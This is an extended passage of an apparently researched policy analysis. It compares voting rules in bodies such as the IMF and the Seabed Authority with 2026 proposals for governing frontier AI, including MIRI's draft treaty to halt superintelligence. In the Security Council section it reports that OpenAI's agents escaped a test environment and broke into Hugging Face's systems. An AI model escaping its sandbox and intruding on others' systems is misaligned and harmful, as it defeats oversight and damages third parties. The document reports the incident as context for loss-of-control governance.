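Forethought reports that the Authority rejected weighted voting in 1994 and lost the United States as a member for that reason. Earlier history gives the claim some support. Wolfrum notes that in 1982 the American delegation complained that the Authority would not give a proportionate voice to the countries its decisions affected most.

But the United States also objected to other parts of the 1982 text, which limited seabed production, required companies to share technology, and made members help finance the Authority's own mining company. The text also allowed a later conference to change the system by a three-quarters majority, which could have imposed new terms on the United States without its consent.

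The 1994 agreement removed all of these provisions. It also created the voting groups and guaranteed a Council seat to the country that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force that year, which was the United States. The Clinton administration signed the agreement and asked the Senate to approve both it and the Convention. The lack of weighted votes therefore cannot explain why the United States stayed out after 1994, since its government had accepted other protections instead.

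The obstacle since then has been the Senate, where approval needs a two-thirds vote. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators said they opposed the Convention, just enough to defeat it. Opponents objected to giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of their revenue. Giving the United States more votes in the Authority would not have removed that objection, because the Authority would still have controlled access to the minerals.

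If the United States had joined the Seabed Authority, it would have had less power to block most Council decisions than it has to block the IMF's most important ones, because it would have needed the support of two of the other three members of the consumer group. It would have needed only one of them to stop the Council from rejecting a recommended mining plan. It could have blocked the mining rules by itself, since they require consensus. By staying out, it gave up a veto over rules that its companies might one day have had to follow.

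### American permits outside the Authority

The United States licenses seabed mining under its own 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. It regards mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, according to the Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). As of January 2026, the Authority still had no final rules for commercial mining, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026).

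The Metals Company applied for an American permit through a US subsidiary in April 2025. A year later the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) found that an expanded application met the law's requirements. The application covers exploration and commercial mining across about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. In May 2026 NOAA also certified an application to explore a separate area of about 122,000 square kilometres. Certification is a step in the review and does not grant a licence, contrary to the Investing News Network's headline.

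Conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September. They argue that it certified an exploration application without publishing documents the public was entitled to see, including studies of the likely effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on an exploration licence and a commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

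The Council cannot cancel an American permit by vote, and an emergency order would not bind the United States. But the Authority's members can make mining under such a permit less profitable. The Convention forbids them to recognise mineral rights that a company claims outside the Authority's system, so the company could have trouble processing or selling its metals in countries that enforce this duty. As with aviation safety, the pressure would depend on which countries control the markets the company needs.

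### Protecting contributors or interests

The IMF's method protects governments that provide a large share of the money, whatever their reason for opposing a decision, while the Seabed Authority's method protects states with a particular stake in mining, even if they are small or poor. For example, three metal exporters can defend their mines against competition even if they contribute very little to the Authority's budget.

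Grouped voting depends on the founders choosing the right interests to represent. The Authority has no group for states whose main concern is damage to the ocean. These states can block an ordinary decision if they gather more than a third of the votes or win over a majority in one of the groups. To reject a recommended mining plan, however, they need a majority in every group.

The groups can also become outdated, though less easily than IMF quotas, because the Assembly draws up new lists of qualifying consumers, investors and exporters before each Council election. The seat reserved for the United States is an exception, because it depends on which economy was largest in 1994. Wolfrum compares it to a permanent seat on the Security Council.

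Founders can combine the two methods. The Seabed Authority guarantees its five largest contributors a place on its Finance Committee until the Authority can pay its administrative costs from other income. That committee decides by consensus, and the Council and Assembly must base financial decisions on its recommendations, so each large contributor can veto spending.

As Wolfrum described it in 1995, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN lender to poor farming regions, once split 1,800 votes equally among developed countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. The first two groups divided most of their votes according to contributions, while the other developing countries shared theirs equally. A large donor therefore had more influence within its own group, but no group could gain a majority by giving more money.

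## The UN's advisory AI bodies and the 2026 call for a new institution

States want the loans that the IMF controls and the mining rights that the Seabed Authority controls, so governments bargained hard over the voting rules of both. The UN's two AI bodies control nothing comparable and can only advise. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries called for a stronger institution but proposed no voting rule or penalties.

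### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly set the terms for both bodies in resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting where governments discuss policy, with companies and researchers taking part.

The panel has 40 members, who do not represent their governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres held an open call for nominations and proposed a list, which the Assembly approved in February 2026. The vote was overwhelming, although the United States strongly objected, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States could not veto the appointments. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the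 Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

Governments do not vote on the AI panel's findings, whereas they approve the main summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line. Line-by-line approval gives each government a chance to weaken a finding, but also makes it harder for a government to dismiss the result later. The AI panel can work faster and more independently, but no state has committed to the panel's conclusions.

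The Dialogue first met on 25 September 2025, according to Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) reports that the United States stayed away from the launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state, order an inspection or punish anyone. The Assembly could not have given either body these powers over states, because it does not have them itself.

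### What the September call proposes

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It carried the names of the European Commission's president and of 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. By mid-October, more than 30 countries had signed, according to *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026).

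None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the first signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that Japan and India were missing too. The most important absences were those of the United States and China, where companies develop most frontier AI.

The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The call does not define those thresholds or specify who would vote on what. The voting rules of existing bodies could be models.

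| Function | What the call leaves open | One existing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Whether a standard binds states that voted against it | ICAO's Council adopts standards by two thirds, and a state can opt out by notifying a difference |
| Enabling verification | Who can start an inspection, and who can stop it | An OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it |
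| Convening states | Who decides that a system has crossed a threshold | WHO's Director-General declares a health emergency without a vote |

The rule for starting a meeting could matter a great deal, even though convening states looks like the mildest of the three functions. If states had to vote on whether a model had crossed a threshold, the developer's home country could lobby for delay. The meeting would follow automatically if the institution's own experts decided, but they would need access to the model. The call does not explain what governments could do once they had met.

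Stubb himself prefers a body within the UN that resembles the IAEA. He would keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link to the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre has made the same comparison. He would also welcome action by the G7 or the G20.

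These options would give the United States and China a veto at different stages. If an agency modelled on the IAEA relied on the Security Council for sanctions, either country could veto them. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block a text there before any agency existed. The G7 would exclude China but would still need American agreement.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

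Two days after the call's launch, France used its month as president of the UN Security Council to convene a meeting on AI. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio told the Council that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human".

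Bengio called for licensing frontier AI, which goes further than anything in the September call. Depending on its design, a licensing system requires a company to get a regulator's permission before developing or releasing a model. If national regulators issued the licences, an international body could set the conditions but would depend on each government to apply them. If the international body issued them, its members would need to decide how many votes it takes to refuse one, and whether a model could go ahead when they failed to agree.

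The heads of two leading AI companies asked for less. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to test models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A narrow agreement is easier to reach because each government knows in advance what it is giving up, but it would not cover the loss of control over AI systems, which Amodei also named as a major risk.

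Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". "Superintelligence" is the Trump administration's term for frontier AI. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he urged each country to make its own laws. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

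This fear of drift helps explain why the United States opposes even bodies that can only advise. A government can ignore a panel's advice, but that advice can establish facts and definitions that other governments later use to justify binding rules. The great powers made much the same argument in 1945 to defend their veto over investigations.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he said AI should not become a game for rich countries and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking a technological monopoly. A week earlier, China's foreign ministry had described the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Global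 Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. China's position is much friendlier than the American one, but supporting cooperation commits China to little. Admitting foreign inspectors to a Chinese data centre would be a far harder concession, and Fu did not offer it in the remarks dpa-AFX reported.

IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticises the meeting for giving most of the outside speaking slots to technology executives and for not considering the Finnish-Norwegian proposal. The second criticism is easy to answer on enforcement, because the United States could have vetoed any resolution creating an institution with binding powers. The proposal's supporters therefore had better prospects elsewhere.

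### The Paris call and talks between the United States and China

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France held an online meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. Six states signed the resulting "Paris call for AI safety and security": Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the September call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

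The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when necessary. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions for companies that break their promises. Having the companies sign directly avoids waiting for each government to pass a law, but leaves each company to decide how far to comply.

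Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and the leaders of Britain and Japan joined the meeting, according to the news site Arab48. None of their governments signed. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain plans to address AI during its G20 presidency in 2027.

The United States has been more willing to negotiate with China directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on 24 September, and Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The two governments then agreed to a dialogue on AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government can be outvoted in two-party talks, because any agreement needs the consent of both. That protects the United States from the "drift" Kratsios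 described, and the talks could produce rules for the two countries that matter most. But other countries would have no say in those rules, and no independent body would check compliance.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

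The organisation therefore has a founding treaty, unlike the September and Paris calls. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, says in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that the organisation's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source AI. The account mentions no voting rule, inspections or penalties.

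These functions resemble those of a technical union more than those of the IAEA. The organisation's members could therefore accept majority voting, as governments did in the nineteenth-century unions. But technical standards can favour the companies whose products already meet them. So even if the organisation never punishes anyone, it will matter whether China can block a standard, or pass one with the support of a few partners.

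Kazakhstan is a founding member of the Chinese organisation, and its president also signed the September call, so countries do not divide neatly into rival camps. A country can easily join both while neither imposes heavy duties. Joining both would become harder if they adopted conflicting standards or if one restricted trade with non-members, as the Montreal Protocol does.

### Should advice come before enforcement?

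Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue for an international AI organisation that would begin with discussion and non-binding standards and could acquire stronger powers later. Starting this way should attract more members, because governments risk little by joining a body that can only advise. Advice is also easier to correct than a treaty, which is useful while experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities. If governments later want binding rules, they can start from definitions and evidence they already share.

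Several institutions started with weak powers and gained stronger ones later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to cooperate in research on the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. The IAEA and the world trade system also operated for years before gaining their stronger powers. Baruch, by contrast, insisted from the start that punishment be certain, and his proposal did not lead to a treaty.

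These examples suggest that an institution's powers can grow, but that this may take a long time. They are also all successes, and bodies that remained advisory are easier to overlook. The quick progress on ozone owed much to a discovery made outside the institution. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the year of the Vienna Convention. A frightening AI incident might have a similar effect, but if it were severe enough, the new powers would come too late to prevent the harm that prompted them.

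A more basic difficulty is that a body usually needs fresh consent to gain new powers, so states that benefit from a weak institution can refuse to strengthen it. Permanent members of the Security Council, for example, can block any amendment that would limit their veto. Founders could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start how powers may grow. A treaty could make incident reporting voluntary at first and let two thirds of the members make it compulsory later, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits. But a cautious government would see that clause as a promise to accept binding rules and might refuse to join, which would lose the main advantage of starting with advice.

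The American position is also a problem for the advice-first argument. If weak powers were enough to attract reluctant states, the United States should have accepted a scientific panel that can't bind anyone. Its objection suggests that some governments judge a body by what it might become. But an American minister attended the Paris meeting, and the United States agreed to talks with China, so the forum and the other participants may matter as much as a body's powers.

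Advice can still work without the consent of the state it concerns if others act on it. IPS Journal cites the Financial Action Task Force, which governments created in 1989 to combat money laundering, as an example of how quickly they can set up a useful body. The task force's recommendations are not legally binding, but it names countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere may then treat business with those countries as risky. An AI body could similarly publish test results that governments use to keep an unsafe model out of their markets. This would pressure a company that needs foreign customers. It would do much less about a model that a company or government uses only at home, and a country that shut out American AI might suffer more than the company it excluded.

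Komaitis doubts that a single institution is the right goal. He supports the call's demands for testing and independent evaluation but wants a network of separate organisations, like those that run the internet, where one body develops technical standards and regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks. Such an arrangement would be harder for one government to block or capture than a single agency. The comparison is weaker on enforcement, because a computer network that ignores the internet's standards has trouble connecting to others, whereas an AI model can work well without passing a safety test.

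His argument about expertise is more persuasive. A few companies control much of the computing power, money and skilled staff, so governments may depend on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. Even an agency with strong penalties would have this problem if its inspectors could not test models themselves. Building the capacity to test models does not require the United States or China to agree to a new treaty, but testing the most advanced models before release does require permission from their developers or from the governments with authority over those developers.

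## Draft AI treaties with binding powers

The leaders who issued the September 2026 call did not say who would vote in the institution they wanted. Several researchers had already drafted treaties. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The United States and China would jointly make almost every collective decision, but any member could use force against a prohibited AI project without a vote.

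The authors think that developers are not on track to control AI much more capable than humans, and that building it could lead to human extinction. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades.

### The Council and the technical body

The draft limits the amount of computation that developers may use to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller runs would need none. The upper limit is strict, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Governments would also have to move all clusters of AI chips except small ones into monitored sites. The cut-off is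 the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections. It would also appoint a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, and could recall the Director-General. The technical body would track chips, monitor training and keep the limits up to date.

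Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and gives each member a veto over decisions by the technical body. It does not define consensus, so a member that stays silent might not block a decision, which is the rule at the WTO. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the rule as "unanimous consensus", which suggests that both Council members must agree. While the Council has only two members, a simple majority would also require both votes.

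Both powers must agree on a Director-General, and the draft has no rule for filling the post if they don't. Either power could therefore keep the post empty, as the United States did with the seats on the WTO's appeals body, and nobody could then use the Director-General's emergency powers. Both must also agree to recall a Director-General, so one power alone cannot dismiss an official whose decisions it dislikes.

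### Lowering the limit on AI training

Suppose researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the technical body wants to lower the legal limit from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the limit at once, without a vote. If the Director-General lowered it from 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 March, the new limit would bind every member that day. A French company partway through a run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP would have to stop, and could resume only with the technical body's approval. The lower limit would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If the United States approved it and China did not, the limit would return to 10²⁴ FLOP on 31 March.

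The draft is less clear on whether China could reverse the change sooner. Each Council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but Article III states that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days". MIRI describes them as lasting "up to thirty days", which would allow an earlier veto. Negotiators would need to settle this, because a veto on the first day would make the emergency power useless against a Council member determined to continue. The draft also does not specify whether the Director-General could reissue the order after it lapsed.

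The rule for less urgent changes is ambiguous too. Article III lets the technical body "propose" them, while Article XIV lets it make them unless the Council vetoes them. If Article XIV prevails, a routine change would stand if the Council did not act, but an emergency change would not. A Director-General who feared deadlock would then have a reason to treat an urgent danger as routine.

The default matters because a fixed limit becomes weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train this year would take 10²⁴ next year and no longer exceed the limit. To keep such models illegal, the Council would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and either member could block a cut by withholding approval.

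The draft also bans research into more efficient training, which should slow the erosion, but it acknowledges that some progress may continue. It defends the consensus rule for amendments as a safeguard against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But the rule also makes the agreement harder to strengthen, which may be the greater problem if AI keeps improving.

### An inspection aimed at a Council member

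Suppose American satellite images suggest an undeclared data centre in western China. The United States notifies China, the Director-General and the Council. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain the site within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States can request a challenge inspection, but Article X requires the Council to approve it by consensus. The draft does not exclude the accused state from the decision, so China could block the inspection, and the United States could do the same if China accused it.

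If China agreed, it would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both governments would have to approve the inspectors, and the technical body would help prepare lists of acceptable inspectors in advance. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed that limit.

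Countries outside the Council would have less protection. If India joined the treaty and the two powers agreed to inspect one of its data centres, India could object to particular inspectors but not to the inspection itself. Either power could still protect an ally by refusing to approve an inspection.

The authors modelled these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but did not adopt the OPCW's reverse vote or its exclusion of the accuser and the accused. They call challenge inspections "a critical function" because members may otherwise fear that their rivals are cheating, but the veto is most useful to a power that is cheating.

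The OPCW's rules would work differently in a Council of two. Excluding the accused would leave only the accuser to vote. A reverse vote, in which both members must agree to stop an inspection, would have the same effect, because the accuser would never agree. Each power could then inspect the other whenever it chose, within the limit of 20 inspections a year.

This may be less one-sided than it seems, because both powers would have the same right. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, each side could inspect the other's weapons sites without a vote, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But most were to sites the host had declared. A challenge inspection could reach a secret military building unrelated to AI, so even an honest government might insist on a right to refuse.

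The two powers would have other ways to detect cheating. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, wherever it took place. The technical body would have to give both governments all its information, and each government would gather its own intelligence. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The veto over inspections would therefore matter most for secret sites.

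These rules make it easier to prevent a training run than to interrupt one. China's inspectors could stop an American run from starting by withholding their approval. If the model later behaved worryingly, the technical body could order a pause, but the United States could apparently cancel the order with its veto over the body's decisions.

### What needs a collective decision

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or make the violator give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend that members use force. Recommendations need the same consensus as binding orders, and the accused can vote on both. The draft has no equivalent of the UN Charter's duty to abstain.

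| Step | Who decides | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | Either country's inspectors |
| Pausing a training run | Technical body | Either Council member |
| Challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | Either Council member |
| Finding a violation, ordering the surrender of hardware, or recommending sanctions or force | Council, by consensus | Either Council member |
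| Trade restrictions, asset freezes or visa bans | Any member state alone | Nobody in advance |
| Cyberattack, seizure of chips or military strike | Any member state alone | Nobody in advance |

The last row describes what Article XII calls "Protective Actions". A member may take them if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying, or is about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The target does not have to be a member. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must try other measures first except in an emergency. It must also publish its reasons and stop once the danger has ended. Other members promise not to retaliate.

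Under this draft, the United States and China must agree before the Council can recommend an embargo, but a single state can bomb a data centre without anyone's approval. We would expect the more coercive measure to need more votes. The Council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise a state that acted unnecessarily or disproportionately. Such a finding also takes consensus, so the United States and China could each block one against themselves, but a smaller state could not.

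Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. They would rather state the conditions for such action openly, partly to deter violators, and they set short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for the Council's ruling. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition of former rivals. This makes the lack of a vote less surprising, since countries do not usually give their allies a veto over their own defence. Those who called the veto irrelevant to the Baruch Plan used similar reasoning.

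However, the draft makes it easier to justify force by presuming that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. If the Director-General lowered the limit overnight, a training run that was lawful the day before could be used to justify an attack. The requirements of necessity and last resort should rule this out in most cases, but the attacking state judges first whether it has met them.

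The legal basis is also doubtful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members can promise each other not to retaliate, but that promise does not bind non-members.

### Why the Council has only two members

The authors argue that no agreement would work without both the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two governments would therefore need to restrain each other first and then persuade or force other countries to comply.

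They also favor a small Council because two governments could revise the rules faster than a conference of 190 if AI capabilities changed suddenly. This is true when the two agree, but there is no third member to break a deadlock. The draft lets the Director-General act first in an emergency, which suggests that even a small Council may be too slow.

The better argument for a veto is that both powers need to join, and neither is likely to accept a treaty that lets other countries order it to give up its AI chips. But this justifies a veto over measures against the two powers themselves much more than a veto over inspections in other countries. Negotiators could keep the first veto and drop the second, although each power might still want to protect its allies.

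The authors acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to accept such an agreement. They suggest that the United States and China begin with joint declarations and limited exchanges of information, then set up secure channels between officials and test verification methods. The dialogue the two governments agreed to in September 2026 might lead to such steps, but it does not commit either government to a limit on training.

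### Countries without a vote

An amendment takes effect for all members as soon as the two governments on the Council approve it, without ratification by the others. The other members can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt, and can attend a review conference every three years. They do not vote on amendments, whereas countries that are outvoted under the Montreal Protocol have at least taken part in the vote.

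A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, before it goes, destroy or hand over its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face military action if there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These terms prevent a country from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving, but they also make withdrawal a poor remedy for a country that thinks the Council is treating it unfairly.

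Taiwan would be in the most awkward position. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would vote on that limit, but Taiwan would not. The paper suggests that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement's principles, much as it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. This would avoid a dispute over whether Taiwan can sign treaties, but would give it no influence over the Council.

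The Netherlands would have a similar complaint, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The agreement could not work without these supplier countries, so they would have considerable bargaining power before joining, but they would lose much of it afterwards unless they had secured a seat.

Scher and colleagues answer that voting power should reflect each country's importance to AI development. Other countries would gain protection from superintelligence and could keep using AI chips under supervision. The Council could also invite some of them to its discussions and share sensitive information with them. Only Council members would have to pay for the regular budget, although this would be small compared with the cost to companies that could no longer train new models.

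Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, however, and Article XII allows attacks on non-members as well as members. The paper predicts that the influence of the United States and China will bring in nearly every country. If so, some governments will have joined mainly to avoid punishment, and they may cooperate less willingly with inspectors than governments that helped write the rules.

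### Enlarging the Council

The draft leaves Council membership to negotiation. Its commentary notes that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the agreement serves their interests. Countries with particular influence over AI development might also receive seats.

But the draft does not set criteria or a date for adding members. Changing the governance structure requires an amendment, so either founding member can block a new member. Six months after publishing the draft, MIRI described the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

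Enlarging the Council would also make decisions harder to reach, because every new member would have a veto. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others. A Council of two would approve it 81 per cent of the time, a Council of five 59 per cent, and a Council of ten 35 per cent. Giving more countries a say would lose the speed that justified a small Council, unless the members also gave up unanimity.

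The draft gives the United States and China, by name, the right to approve training runs and to receive all the technical body's information. New members would need a further amendment to gain the same rights as these founders.

### An earlier draft without a veto

An earlier version avoided both main objections to the two-member Council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes an International Superintelligence Agency. Each member would have one vote in its Conference, which would adopt the budget and elect ten members of a 15-seat Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats but have no veto.

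| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states with one vote each | The United States and China |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two thirds of the Council | Both members |
| Keeping an emergency limit after 30 days | Majority of Council members present and voting | Both members |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Prohibited until inspectors from both countries approve |
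| Challenge inspection | Majority of the Council | Both members |
| Finding a violation or calling for sanctions | Majority of the Council | Both members |
| Amending the treaty | Any member can block | Both Council members, with no vote for others |
| Military action | Any member alone | Any member alone |

Under the earlier rules, the United States would need seven allies on the Council to block an inspection of its data centres. The Council could also keep a stricter limit on training much more easily. Its members would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Since the quorum is ten, six states could keep the new limit in force even if the United States and China both voted against it.

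The rules for training runs changed too. Under the earlier draft, a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend that period. This protected developers from delay, but an overworked agency might have allowed a dangerous run by mistake. The later draft prevents that mistake but also lets either power stop the other's research for political reasons.

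The earlier draft is fairer to countries outside the two powers, and its Council could act against either power, so the two are less likely to accept it. Both already accept majority votes on the IAEA's Board, but each can veto any UN sanctions that might follow. The proposed agency's Council could vote by simple majority to order a country to give up AI hardware, and neither power could veto the order.

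Neither version requires more votes for coercion than for advice. The earlier draft requires a two-thirds majority only for decisions about the Director-General and for exemptions from the training limits, so exempting a large medical model could take more votes than finding a country guilty.

### Other ways to trigger a ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft requires members to review the limit at least once a year and to negotiate the creation of an agency that would adjust it. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The articles on the limits, the agency and the yearly conference contain no voting rule, so governments would still have to decide how many votes it would take to tighten or end the ban. Members would report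 suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto sanctions.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most powerful models for twenty years. National agencies, company oversight and an international treaty would enforce the ban. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the plan mostly leaves out the politics and incentives of enforcement. National agencies could act without an international vote on each case, but a government that wants its companies to win the AI race may not police them strictly.

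Another approach lets experts decide when a ban should begin. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". Under this treaty, governments would pause AI development once AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, judged the risks unacceptable (Otto, 2025, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*). Governments could sign before they agreed on how dangerous AI is, since they would have to pause only if the institutes found a serious danger.

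Unlike WHO's Director-General, the institutes could oblige governments to act, but they might disagree with one another. If every institute had to support a pause, the American or Chinese one could block it. If one institute's support were enough, a government could use its own institute to halt a rival's industry. Requiring a majority would avoid both problems, but only if the institutes were independent of their governments and had access to the models.

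*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would separate scientific advice from political decisions. A commission would give the advice, a council would make the main political decisions, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. This is closer to how the IAEA works. It would make governments responsible for a ban but also let them ignore the evidence for one.

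### Certifying countries and restricting their trade

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an International AI Organization certify countries rather than companies. It would assess whether a country's regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. Participating governments would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Aviation safety ratings work in a similar way.

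Each government would apply sanctions under its own laws, so the organisation would not need to order them. The vote on certification would therefore largely determine whether a country faced a penalty. Suppose a council of 15 states needed ten votes for any decision. Six members could then block a country's first certificate. If certificates lasted until the council voted to remove them, six members could also protect a certified country whose standards had fallen. Requiring regular renewal would let six members block a certificate again, but would also give them repeated chances to punish a country for unrelated reasons.

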